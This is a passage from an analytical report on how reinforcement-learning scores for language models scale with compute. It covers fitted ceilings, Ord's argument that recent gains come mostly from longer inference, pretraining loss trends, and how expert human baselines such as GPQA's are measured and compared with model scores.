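| Run | Ceiling | $C_{\text{mid}}$ (GPU-hours) | GPU-hours to make 90% of the total gain |
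|---|---|---|---|
| ScaleRL, 8-billion-parameter model | 0.610 | 2,542 | about 8,000 |
| Longer answers (up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) | 0.645 | 11,272 | about 36,000 |
| Larger batches (2,048 instead of 768) | 0.645 | 10,909 | about 40,000 |
| Larger model (Llama-4 Scout) | 0.710 | 4,242 | about 16,000 |

Longer answers and larger batches both raised the ceiling by 0.035, which is more than the margin of error. They also slowed the run, and reaching 90% of the gain took four to five times as much compute, so both changes would have seemed harmful in a run with little compute.

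The larger model, Scout, gave the biggest improvement. Scout is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only some of its weights for each token. It passed the 8-billion-parameter model's best score with a sixth of the RL compute, although this comparison leaves out the extra compute needed to pretrain a larger model.

Other changes had little effect on the ceiling. With batch size fixed, using 8 to 32 attempts per problem gave ceilings between 0.585 and 0.610, about the variation that chance could produce. Training on code along with mathematics left the mathematics ceiling at 0.595, so adding code didn't noticeably help or hurt.

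New training problems could also change the ceiling, but the experiments provide little evidence of how much. The mathematics runs all used the same pool of problems, and runs with more compute went through that pool more times. In the early, short experiments, the fitted ceiling rose when the team dropped problems that the model had learned to solve at least 90% of the time, presumably because the model could learn more from the remaining ones.

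### A curve priced in dollars

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6*, from October 2026, gives one of the few public curves that relate a benchmark score to money. The benchmark, DeepSWE, is a set of long software development tasks, and each point on the curve averages three attempts per task. The larger model, Pro, has about a trillion parameters and uses 42 billion of them for each token. The smaller model, Flash, has 310 billion and uses 15 billion.

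| Model | Cost of RL | DeepSWE score before RL | DeepSWE score after RL | Average cost per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | $2.6 million | 58.4 | 72.6 | about $183,000 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | $0.9 million | 48.7 | 65.7 | about $53,000 |

Flash gained more points than Pro for about a third of the money. It is cheaper to run, and it started lower, so it had more room to improve. But after $0.9 million of RL, Flash still scored below Pro's final score, and the average cost per point doesn't measure what the next point would cost. Xiaomi didn't estimate where either curve would level off, so it isn't clear how much the models would have improved with more RL.

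By the percentages given earlier, roughly $1.14 million of Pro's $2.6 million went to rollout (generating the attempts), $1.13 million to training (updating the weights) and $330,000 to grading. Xiaomi's published timelines cover 30 steps for each model. If those were the complete runs, Pro made about 750,000 attempts at around $3.50 each. R1-Zero made seven times as many, but Pro's attempts averaged more than 100,000 tokens, because a software task involves many rounds of commands and results.

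Spending on grading seems to have affected how far the scores rose. In a smaller experiment, Xiaomi trained Flash on coding tasks with and without a grading model that compares successful attempts at a task and shifts credit towards the better ones. Without this grader, the attempts quickly grew longer, more of them hit the length limit, and the pass rate stopped improving steadily. With it, the pass rate was still rising when the comparison ended at step 52.

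Xiaomi compared its models' DeepSWE scores only with those of other models, so we can't tell from them whether its models outperformed people. Pro scored 71.9 after a further training stage in which specialist models taught the final one. Xiaomi measured 74.0 for Claude Opus 5 and 73.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol, both of which now have successors.

### Runs that break down

A smooth curve doesn't show the interruptions in the training behind it. Xiaomi's section on RL failures in *MiMo-V2.6* sorts these interruptions into four groups. It doesn't cover the kinds of task that the models failed to learn.

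- Infrastructure failures were mostly memory errors in the GPUs. Pro's run also had to restart after step 14 because the network connection to the grader failed, and Flash's restarted when the machines hosting its cybersecurity tasks crashed.
- Rollout failures came from bad estimates of how long attempts would be. Short attempts finish first, so after each start the scheduling software underestimated the average length, admitted too many attempts at once and ran out of memory.
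- Training failures happened when one group of GPUs received more than 30 times the average number of tokens and ran out of memory.
- Driver failures occurred late in Flash's run, when longer attempts produced more data than the machines preparing the training batches could hold.

These problems all caused delays without making the models worse. Several became more likely as the attempts got longer or varied more in length, which suggests that the engineering gets harder as RL moves to longer tasks.

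Xiaomi also found that RL could spread work unevenly across the model. Pro has 384 sub-networks, called experts, in each of its mixture-of-experts layers, and a component called the router decides which of them process each token. In a test run that let RL change the router, the busiest expert in one layer went from 6 to 16 times the average load within 20 steps, and the share of nearly idle experts rose from 0.5% to 22%. Putting back the original router restored the balance without changing the benchmark scores, so Xiaomi kept the router fixed in the main run.

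In other cases the score does fall. Khatri and colleagues link most of their unstable runs to attempts that hit the length limit before giving an answer. At their usual batch size, once 10% to 15% of attempts hit the limit, performance typically fell and didn't recover without intervention. Their run with DeepSeek's recipe became unstable in this way after 6,000 GPU-hours. A sigmoid can't describe a falling score, so any forecast based on one assumes the run stays stable.

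### The log-linear approximation

To estimate a ceiling, a developer needs a run long enough to start levelling off, and many runs end before that. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, had this problem when they trained small models on human chess games and then used RL to teach them to solve chess puzzles. In most of their runs the data couldn't pin down the ceiling. They used a straight line instead, with compute on a logarithmic scale:

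$$R(C) = R_{\text{ref}} + S \log_{10}(C/C_{\text{ref}})$$

$R_{\text{ref}}$ is the score at some chosen amount of compute $C_{\text{ref}}$, and $S$ is the number of points that each tenfold increase in compute adds. The line is the tangent to the sigmoid at $C_{\text{ref}}$, with a slope of

$$S = B \ln(10) \, \frac{R_{\text{ref}} - R_0}{A - R_0} \, (A - R_{\text{ref}}).$$

The slope is close to zero when the score is near its starting value or the ceiling, and largest halfway between them. A line fitted very early or very late in a run will therefore be too flat for the middle. Shen and colleagues found small fitted slopes on their easiest puzzles, where the stronger models were already close to their ceilings. They also found that the slope and height of the line depend on how the model was pretrained.

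Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports the same pattern for a commercial model. Pass@1 and pass@16 on the training tasks rose log-linearly with the number of RL steps, and accuracy on tasks outside the training data also rose smoothly. The middle of a sigmoid looks like a straight line too, so scores could still level off beyond the range that Meta plotted.

Cheng and colleagues trained a model with 14 billion parameters for 200 steps and fitted both formulas to the same runs. The two curves were often almost impossible to tell apart over those steps. When the team continued to step 350, a run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, but a run on mathematics and code began to level off, and the line increasingly overestimated its scores. So a good fit to the early part of a run doesn't show which formula will hold later.

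In the invented model from the crossing example, the score at $C_{\text{mid}}$ is 0.50, and the tangent to the score curve there rises by about 0.345 for every tenfold increase in compute.

| GPU-hours | Score from the sigmoid | Score from the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 30,000 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| 110,000 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| 280,000 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.79 | 1.19 |

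With three times the compute, the scores predicted by the line and the sigmoid differ by little more than a percentage point. But the line crosses a human score of 0.85 at about 103,000 GPU-hours, and the sigmoid never does. Because the line adds the same number of points for every tenfold increase in compute, with no upper limit, it gives impossible scores above 100% past 280,000 GPU-hours. The line is useful for predicting the next doubling or so of compute, but it is a misleading forecast of whether a model will pass a distant human score.

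Some of this bending comes from measuring performance as a percentage. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) used RL to train small networks from scratch, rather than language models, to play two video games. They compared the trained players' results on the same game levels to give them Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. Elo, which has no maximum, rose log-linearly with compute and extrapolated well over increases of up to a hundredfold, while the raw game score didn't extrapolate reliably. Each tenfold increase in compute added 224 Elo points in one game and 241 in the other. On the usual Elo scale, a gap of that size means the better player wins about four times out of five.

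So a model can keep improving after its percentage score on a benchmark has stopped rising, if the benchmark has no harder tasks to show the improvement. The overall trend in the games was smooth, but in one game the best network size didn't always grow with the compute budget, and Zheng and colleagues doubt that every RL environment has a scaling law.

### What the fits hold fixed

Each fitted curve applies to one model, one set of training data and one method. Developers change all three between releases, so each release has a new curve with a different ceiling. The improvement from OpenAI's o1 to o3, for instance, may not follow a single sigmoid, even though RL compute seems to have grown tenfold between them. A ceiling measured on today's model doesn't limit the next one.

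Khatri and colleagues also fitted their curves only to scores on validation problems from the training pool, and they did not test people on those problems. To apply the crossing formula to a human score, a developer would have to fit the curve to a model's scores on the benchmark that people took, and that curve could rise at a different speed to a different ceiling.

Scores on validation problems and outside benchmarks often rise together, as validation and AIME scores did in the largest run. But runs with small batches stopped improving early on outside benchmarks while their validation scores kept rising. A developer who watched only the validation curve would have wrongly expected the model to keep approaching a human score on those benchmarks. Cheng and colleagues fitted curves directly to outside benchmarks and found that forecasts were more accurate in mathematics, the subject of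 most of the training, than in coding and planning.

The studies also measure compute in different units. Khatri's team counted GPU-hours on a particular Nvidia chip, Meta counted training steps, Xiaomi counted dollars, and Shen's team estimated the number of arithmetic operations. A faster chip or better software lowers the GPU-hours and dollars needed for the same training, so $C_{\text{mid}}$ measured in either unit falls even if the model learns as before. The ceiling is a pass rate, so it doesn't depend on the unit of compute.

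## What pretraining, longer thinking and better methods contribute

A new model's higher score doesn't show how much of the gain came from RL spending, because the base model, training methods and length of reasoning may also have changed. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord tried to separate these causes using public data in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), and concluded that most of the gain came from letting models think for longer.

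### RL at a fixed length of reasoning

RL can improve a model's answers at a given length and can also teach the model to make good use of much longer reasoning. To separate the two effects, Ord used data from Epoch AI to compare two Anthropic models on three benchmarks. One was Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model. The other was the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5, often called Sonnet 3.6, which Ord assumed was the base model for Sonnet 3.7.

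Sonnet 3.7's scores lay close to a straight line when Ord plotted them against the number of tokens it used, on a logarithmic scale. He read off the score on that line at the number of tokens Sonnet 3.6 used. The gap between that score and Sonnet 3.6's real one is the gain from RL at a fixed length, and the rest comes from longer reasoning. If $s_0$ and $s_1$ are the scores before and after RL, $T_0$ is the short length and $T_1$ the long one, then

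$$s_1(T_1) - s_0(T_0) = [s_1(T_0) - s_0(T_0)] + [s_1(T_1) - s_1(T_0)].$$

The first bracket is the RL gain and the second is the gain from thinking longer.

| Benchmark | RL at fixed length | Longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

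On MATH level 5, the longest reasoning used about 30 times as many tokens as the base model, and so cost about 30 times as much per question. The 92% for the mock AIME is probably too high, because the base model scored close to zero there and a straight line fits badly in that range. When Ord used a curve instead, he still found that RL contributed much less than longer reasoning.

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had earlier divided the gain about equally between RL and longer reasoning. They measured the effect of RL by turning off Sonnet 3.7's thinking. Even then, the model wrote about twice as much as the base model before answering, so their estimate of RL's effect included some of the gain from longer reasoning.

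The split between RL and longer answers also depends on which change is counted first. Ord measured what RL adds to short answers, but one could equally well measure what it adds to long ones, $s_1(T_1) - s_0(T_1)$. If the base model gained nothing from writing 30 times as much, all 34 points on MATH would then be attributed to RL. The figures are therefore more useful for working out who pays than for ranking causes, since a developer pays for RL once but most of the gain appears only when somebody also pays for a long answer.

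### How much RL it takes to match longer thinking

Ord's second article, *How Well Does RL Scale?*, looks at what happens as developers add more RL. It starts from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, one plotting the AIME score against RL compute and the other against inference compute. Both compute axes are logarithmic and have no numbers, but Ord judged that each covers about a hundredfold increase.

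Over that range, more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while more RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. Each tenfold increase in RL compute therefore added roughly half as much to the score as a tenfold increase in inference compute. By this estimate, going from 20% to 80% takes 100 times more inference compute or 10,000 times more RL compute.

These are round numbers. A gain of 33 points over two factors of ten is 16.5 points per factor of ten, which would make the RL figure about 4,300. OpenAI's later chart for o3 shows a rise from about 26% to 88% over four factors of ten, which would make the figure about 7,400. RL looks like the much more expensive route with any of these figures.

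If the RL line is half as steep as the token line, ten times as much RL compute raises scores about as much as using $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$ times as many tokens. Ord found roughly this ratio when he compared o1 with o3, which probably had ten times as much RL compute. On SWE-bench and GPQA Diamond, o3 needed about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5. That fits the rule only if GPT-5 had ten times as much RL compute as o3, and OpenAI hasn't published how much it used.

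Ord also compared RL with pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute. Earlier research suggests that 100 times more training compute improves performance about as much as 1,000 times more inference compute, or three factors of ten. Converting from inference to RL doubles that to six factors of ten, so by this estimate a single GPT-sized step would take a million times more RL compute.

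### When RL stops being cheap

Poor returns mattered little while RL was a tiny part of the training bill. If RL costs a fraction $r$ of what pretraining costs, then ten times more RL multiplies the whole bill by

$$\frac{1 + 10r}{1 + r}.$$

| RL compute relative to pretraining | Effect of ten times more RL on the training bill |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09 times |
| 3.75% (R1-Zero) | 1.33 times |
| 10% | 1.8 times |
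| 100% | 5.5 times |
| 1,000% | 9.2 times |

When RL uses as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL raises total training compute from 2 units to 11, a factor of 5.5. Ord took xAI's chart for Grok 4 as a sign that developers were reaching this point. He predicted that another tenfold increase in RL might bring one more jump in reasoning beyond GPT-5, but that scaling RL further would require large increases in total training compute. After that, he expected more compute to help mainly by giving models longer to think.

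More RL can still reduce total compute after this point if enough people use the model. Suppose RL has used as much compute as pretraining, and a developer can reach a certain score either with ten times as much RL or by having the model use 3.2 times as many tokens. The extra RL takes nine times as much compute as pretraining. It saves about 2.2 times the compute the better-trained model will use to serve customers, so it reduces the total if that model's lifetime inference compute is more than about 4.2 times its pretraining compute. A popular model might reach that level, though perhaps not if its developer replaces it after three months.

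Inference bills can also rise because models are doing larger tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this from using more compute relative to what a person would charge for the same task. If one model costs $1 to run on a task that takes a person an hour, and its successor costs $10 on a task that takes a person ten hours, the bill is ten times higher but is still the same fraction of human wages.

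### Weak points in the argument

The RL half of this argument is based on two OpenAI charts, both about AIME. Ord notes that other companies keep their training curves secret, and reasons that none can be scaling much better than OpenAI because their models are about equally good. But companies can reach similar scores with different amounts of RL, different base models and different data.

The charts also don't control for training method. OpenAI may have improved its methods between o1 and o3, so the line through both models could reflect better methods as well as more compute. Khatri and colleagues changed both the ceiling and the steepness of their curves by changing only the training recipe. The slope that Ord measured could therefore reflect OpenAI's methods in 2024 more than RL in general.

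Ord connects the shallow slope to how little a model learns from a pass/fail reward. Per unit of compute, RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information as next-token prediction. Some readers objected that a constant disadvantage would shift the curve to the right on a logarithmic axis without flattening it. The curve flattens only if RL becomes less efficient as training goes on.

Longer answers alone could halve the slope. R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer during training, and each training step takes more compute when the answers are longer. If length grows in proportion to the number of steps, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times more compute allows only ten times more steps. A developer could partly avoid this by controlling answer length.

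The figure of a million is much less certain than the comparison between RL and inference. Ord calls it an educated guess and gets its six factors of ten by multiplying two by 1.5 and then by 2. If RL needed only 1.5 times as many factors of ten as inference, rather than twice as many, the result would be 4.5 factors, or about 32,000 times more RL.

The exchange rate between RL and inference compute applies only to scores that a model can reach with either. An older model's score may level off however long the model thinks, while more RL could raise that limit. Above the older model's limit, more inference compute couldn't replace RL.

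### Pretraining picked up again

Ord's forecast also assumed that pretraining had stalled. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), provided evidence on this in *Perplexity and Intelligence* by publishing the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that this loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the base model gave to each correct next token. A loss of 0.904, for example, means a typical probability of about 40%. OpenAI measured the loss on a held-out sample of its own code.

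Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and has since fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year. This means the typical probability grew by about 2% a year before the change and has grown at a rate of about 17% a year since.

The premise was roughly right when Ord wrote, at least for OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, says GPT-5.2's loss was little better than that of GPT-4, which was almost three years older. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress between the two models came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. The improvement in pretraining began with GPT-5.3.

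Ord suspects the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it but accepts that it's possible, since the test sample is small. OpenAI also changed how its models divide text into tokens and may not have corrected for this, but the change came with GPT-4o, too early to explain a break in 2026.

Pretraining loss doesn't measure what RL adds, as Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). This makes it useful for separating the gain from pretraining from the gain that came later, because when two models have the same loss, most of the difference between them comes from what happened after pretraining. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), oaoage's Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, lists the losses of several OpenAI models beside their scores on AECI, a capability index.

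| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, so the 15.5 points between them came from later training and longer reasoning. The next tenfold increase in RL, from o1 to o3, came with another 6.5 points. Better pretraining put GPT-4.5 ten points ahead of GPT-4o, but it still scored below o1 and o3.

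Pachocki argues that other methods mostly harness the intelligence that pretraining supplies. Even if this is right, those methods raised the index score more than the step from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 did. The table can't show how much of that gain came from RL and how much from longer reasoning, because o1 and o3 had both. The three Claude Sonnet models from 3.5 to 3.7, which scored 130, 133 and 140 on the index, also had nearly equal losses. This fits Ord's assumption that Sonnet 3.6 and 3.7 shared a base model.

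Progress on broader measures sped up as reasoning models arrived. The top score on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures.

The blogger nostalgebraist (2024) later broke the index down by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of comments begun that year. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. One explanation for Anthropic's speedup is that coding agents had started to help with AI development. nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic simply began large-scale reasoning RL later than OpenAI, and the dates fit both explanations.

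Ord's forecast about cost has held up fairly well. Post-training took an estimated 55% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute by the end of 2026, so developers can no longer add much more RL without spending noticeably more. He also suggested that developers may have lost the ability to turn compute into intelligence effectively, but this looks wrong now that pretraining is improving again. Some doubt remains because OpenAI plotted the loss by date. Raschka would like to see it plotted against training compute, which would help show whether more compute or better methods lowered it.

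### Chess models and the best division of compute

Nobody outside the big labs can vary the pretraining and RL of a commercial model separately. Shen and colleagues varied both in chess models, which are small enough to train many times. They pretrained ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on up to 52 billion tokens of human games from the website Lichess. They then fine-tuned the models to write out several possible continuations before choosing a move. In the RL stage, a model got a reward of 1 if it found every move in a puzzle's solution and 0 otherwise.

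The team removed every pretraining game that passed through a puzzle position, to keep the test fair. It ran RL on four of the model sizes (20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters), starting from models with different amounts of pretraining. This gave 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, with 1,000 to 5,000 RL steps per run.

Models with a lower pretraining loss scored higher after RL. The rank correlation between loss and score was 0.93 in magnitude with $10^{16}$ operations of RL compute and 0.99 with $10^{20}$, where 1 would mean that ranking the models by loss gives exactly their ranking by score. RL therefore didn't make up for weak pretraining. Models that had seen more pretraining tokens also gained more from each tenfold increase in RL, with a correlation of 0.84. Model size had a smaller effect on this gain.

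Shen and colleagues combined these findings in one formula:

$$R = f(L) + g(N, T) \log_{10}\!\left(\frac{C_{\text{RL}}}{C_{\text{ref}}}\right)$$

$L$ is the pretraining loss, $N$ the number of parameters, $T$ the number of pretraining tokens and $C_{\text{RL}}$ the RL compute. The function $f$ gives the score at a reference amount of RL compute, $C_{\text{ref}}$, and $g$ gives the number of points that each further tenfold increase in RL compute adds.

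If $g$ behaves like this in large models, Ord's exchange rate holds only for the base model behind o1 and o3, and the better base models of 2026 may improve more from the same increase in RL. It also wouldn't make much sense to assign pretraining and RL fixed shares of the credit, since each affects how much the other helps.

The team then worked out how to divide a total compute budget between pretraining and RL. For the 20-million-parameter model, RL's share in the best measured runs rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. With a small budget, it was better to pretrain for longer, because RL on a weak model achieved little. With larger budgets, extra pretraining added less and RL became the better use of compute.

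The team used the formula to predict scores for combinations it hadn't trained, covering 400 ways of dividing each of 260 budgets. The best RL share for pass@1 was about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters and 28% for one with 680 million, each at the budget where that size first became the best choice. For pass@16, more pretraining was often the better use of compute.

If RL gets 28% of the total compute, it uses about 39% as much as pretraining, leaving aside the fine-tuning stage. R1-Zero's ratio of 3.75% is far below this, and xAI's chart puts Grok 4's far above it. Even so, either company may not have chosen badly, because the best share was still rising at the largest model sizes tested. Extending the trend in a straight line would give a share of about 50% for a trillion-parameter model, but that is more than a thousand times larger than any model in the RL experiments.

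Shen and colleagues checked the pattern on a language model with 1 billion parameters. They pretrained it mostly on mathematical text and saved 14 versions at points from 10 billion to 200 billion tokens. They then gave each version the same fine-tuning, followed by RL on problems from a pool of 24,900. The two main relationships found in chess also held for this model. On 500 held-back problems, lower pretraining loss predicted a higher score after RL, and versions with more pretraining improved faster. The experiment used only one model size, so it gives little evidence about how the best RL share changes with size.

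The team warns against using its numbers as predictions for language models, because its chess models have a vocabulary of only 81 tokens, every puzzle has a single correct solution, and the reasoning needs no general knowledge. It also measured compute in arithmetic operations, counting 10 per parameter for each RL token and 6 for each pretraining token. The same number of operations can take a different amount of time in the two stages, so measuring in GPU-hours or dollars could change the best split of compute between them.

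### Thinking for longer than in training

Ord treats longer reasoning as something that people can buy once RL has made it useful. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) says that how much they can usefully buy depends on the model. A model that used at most 100,000 tokens per task during RL may stop improving beyond that number, or it may keep improving with a million. Tillman calls the ability to keep improving beyond the training limit "compute extrapolation". He thinks that early reasoning models such as o1 and R1 lacked it, and that labs began to master it only in the past year, perhaps only in some domains.

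To define this precisely, one needs a training limit that a few unusually long tasks can't distort. Tillman chooses the amount $N$ such that 99% of training compute goes to tasks that use no more than $N$ each. The extrapolation ceiling is the multiple of $N$ at which performance stops improving. The slope $p$ compares progress beyond $N$ with the earlier trend:

$$\text{score}(x) = f(N) + p\,[f(x) - f(N)]$$

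Here $f$ is a curve fitted to the scores below $N$, and $x$ is some larger amount of compute. Suppose a model scores 50% at $N$ and the curve predicts 70% at ten times $N$. If the model scores 60% there, the slope is 0.5. A slope of 1 would mean the old trend continues, and a slope of 0 would mean extra thinking no longer helps.

Extrapolation can reduce how much RL a developer has to buy, because the developer can train on shorter attempts and let customers pay for longer ones when they need them. Without it, a model that is to think ten times as long needs RL on attempts that long, which is expensive. Khatri's run with longer answers needed more than four times as much compute to make 90% of its gain. A model that extrapolates might score below people at its usual length but above them when it thinks longer, with no further RL. A benchmark with a tight token limit would not show this.

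Outsiders have trouble measuring compute extrapolation because they don't know how much compute labs use per task in training. Tillman expects the highest ceilings in areas such as mathematics and cybersecurity, where a model can easily tell whether it is making progress.

### Better methods and falling costs

Developers can also raise scores by using compute more efficiently. Kaplan writes that this kind of algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, while the largest training runs of 2025 had already used more. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, an earlier outside study by Ho and colleagues (December 2025), estimated that efficiency improved about sixfold a year.

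Algorithmic progress can happen in pretraining or in RL. The rounding fix in Khatri's experiments is an RL example. A developer comparing models trained before and after such a fix could easily credit the improvement to extra compute.

Finding better methods also takes compute. Khatri's whole study used at least four times as much compute as its largest run. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Some of a lab's RL spending therefore raises scores by helping the lab find better methods, and the final model's RL compute doesn't include that spending.

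Better methods also help make long reasoning affordable. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell much faster than average, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later, a 750-fold drop.

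If the price of reaching a given score falls 13-fold a year, a score that costs 30 times more because of long reasoning would return to the original price in about 16 months. Ord's objection to paying for long answers every time is therefore weaker for scores that models reached a year or two ago. To set a new record, a developer still has to pay today's price for the longest reasoning that helps.

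## How a human baseline is measured

The crossing formula takes the human score as given, but researchers have to measure it, and the result depends on whom they recruit, how many people take part, how much time and practice participants get, what tools they can use and how much they are paid.

The conditions under which people are tested can alone decide whether a model outscores them. For *HumanVQA*, researchers at the California Institute of Technology asked people questions about images from ten benchmarks. Online participants got 66.9% right when they saw the image for 80 milliseconds and then the question, and 81.0% when they read the question first and had unlimited time to look at the image. Of the 20 models tested on the same questions, 13 beat people who saw the image briefly, and 6 beat people who had unlimited time.

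The answer format also affected scores. On a subset of the questions, people scored 16 to 21 points lower when they chose from the benchmarks' original options (up to five) than when they chose between two. On V*, a benchmark about small details in large images, the published human score is 98.95%, but participants never averaged more than 60.6%. The images had a fixed size on the screen, so some details may have been too small to see.

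### GPQA's several expert scores

GPQA, the set of graduate-level science questions, has at least four expert scores in circulation.

| Score | Who answered | Which questions |
|---|---|---|
| 34% | Skilled non-experts with web access | The wider benchmark |
| 65% | GPQA's expert checkers | The wider benchmark |
| 74% | GPQA's expert checkers, discounting clear mistakes they recognized afterwards | The wider benchmark |
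| 81.3% | GPQA's expert checkers | The Diamond subset |
| 69.7% | Probably OpenAI's own experts | The Diamond subset |

The 34%, 65% and 74% scores come from people who checked the questions for Rein and colleagues, who created GPQA. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), the experts had or were working towards PhDs in the relevant fields. The non-experts spent more than 30 minutes on average with unrestricted web access but scored little better than the 25% expected from guessing.

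Checkers' scores don't always make a good human baseline. *Tampered ML* (2026), a benchmark of judgement about machine-learning research, warns against treating its checkers' success rates as human performance. The checkers could mark a comparison as unclear, and they were deliberately given a larger share of items that models found difficult.

For the Diamond subset, GPQA's makers kept 198 questions that both experts had answered correctly and most non-experts had got wrong. LabIndex, a catalogue of benchmarks, gives the experts' score on Diamond as 81.3%. The score would be 100% if both experts had answered every question correctly at the first try, so the makers presumably also accepted some questions where an expert recognized a mistake afterwards.

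This kind of selection inflates the checkers' score. Suppose an expert has a 90% chance of solving each question in half of a pool and a 40% chance in the other half, for an average of 65%. If the makers keep only the questions that two such experts both solve, those two score 100% on what remains. A third, equally good expert would score about 82%, because the first two solved some of the harder questions by luck. The selection lowers non-experts' scores, so 34% is probably too high a baseline for Diamond.

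OpenAI recruited its own experts with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 outperformed them, scoring 77.3% in a single attempt. The text of the announcement doesn't give the experts' score, how many took part, how long they had or how much they were paid.

Most people quote 69.7% as the expert score. The UK government's guide to running the test, *GPQA*, credits this number to the original paper, but the blog post *Improvement in reasoning performance of LLMs over time* (2026) notes that it doesn't seem to appear in the preprint. The number more likely comes from OpenAI's experts, who answered the Diamond questions. There are 198 of these, and 138 correct answers would give 69.7%.

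o1 beat one expert score on GPQA Diamond and fell short of the other. Selection explains at least part of the difference between the two expert scores, and the experts may also have worked under different conditions. OpenAI doesn't mention whether its experts answered only questions in their own fields. The blog post points out that nobody expects a biologist to do well in physics. It estimates that if an expert's own field made up a third of the test and they got all of those questions right, an overall score of 69.7% would mean about 55% on the rest. Assuming a perfect score in their own field looks too generous, since GPQA's checkers got only 65% in theirs.

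o1's scores also varied widely by subject, with 92.8% in physics, 69.2% in biology and 64.7% in chemistry, so its lead over the experts' overall 69.7% came entirely from physics. Without the experts' scores by subject, we can't tell whether o1 outscored the chemists on the chemistry questions.

Errors in the answer key limit everyone's score. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) had new experts review the GPQA Diamond questions and marked seven as unreliable because these experts disagreed with the question writers. If the key is wrong on all seven, an expert who knew every answer would score 96.5%. By September 2026 the best model on Vals AI's leaderboard had scored 95.45%, so errors in the key could affect the ranking of the top models more than differences in their scientific knowledge.

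### The margin of error

Even a well-run test gives an uncertain score. If experts answer a share $p$ of $n$ questions correctly, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For a score of 70% on 198 questions, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3/198} \approx 0.033$. The 95% margin is 1.96 times as large, or about 6 points, so the experts' underlying score could plausibly be from 64% to 76%. Halving the margin would take about 800 questions.

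o1's score has a similar margin. Its lead over 69.7% was 7.6 points, and the margin on that difference is almost 9 points if the experts' errors and the model's are unrelated. Chance could therefore just about explain o1's lead. If people and the model tend to miss the same questions, the margin is smaller, but calculating it would take their answers to each question, which OpenAI hasn't published.

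This calculation treats the experts as interchangeable. If they differ in ability, a small group may happen to be unusually strong or weak. With $m$ experts who each answer an equal share of the questions, and whose abilities have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the standard error becomes approximately

$$\text{SE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2}{m}}.$$

If the experts' abilities have a standard deviation of 10 points, the margin of error grows from 6 points to about 9 with ten experts and about 12 with four. Adding questions reduces only the error from having a limited number of questions. An evaluator has to recruit more experts to reduce the error from differences in their abilities, and even a large sample doesn't correct for recruiting the wrong people.

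### One expert, the best expert or all of them

The same answers can produce very different human scores, depending on how evaluators combine them. Suppose three experts take a test, and each solves a random 60% of the questions, independently of the others. Their average score is 60%. The chance that all three miss a given question is $0.4^3 = 0.064$, so if a question counts as solved when any of them solves it, the expected score is 93.6%.

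| How the evaluator combines the three experts | Human score |
|---|---|
| Average | 60% |
| Highest total score by one expert | about 63% |
| Questions that at least two experts solve | 64.8% |
| Questions that at least one expert solves | 93.6% |

The three would score 93.6% as a team only if they could always recognize the right answer when one of them found it. The figure also depends on their successes being independent. If all three could solve exactly the same questions, every row would be 60%. Real experts are somewhere in between, and specialists from different fields are probably closer to independence than three people from one laboratory.

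A model's score also depends on how many answers it generates and how the final one is chosen. On the 2024 AIME, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem and 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers. It reached 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 answers. Comparing that 93% with the score of the average contestant, who sits the exam once, would mix two kinds of score.

### TasteVal's expert baseline

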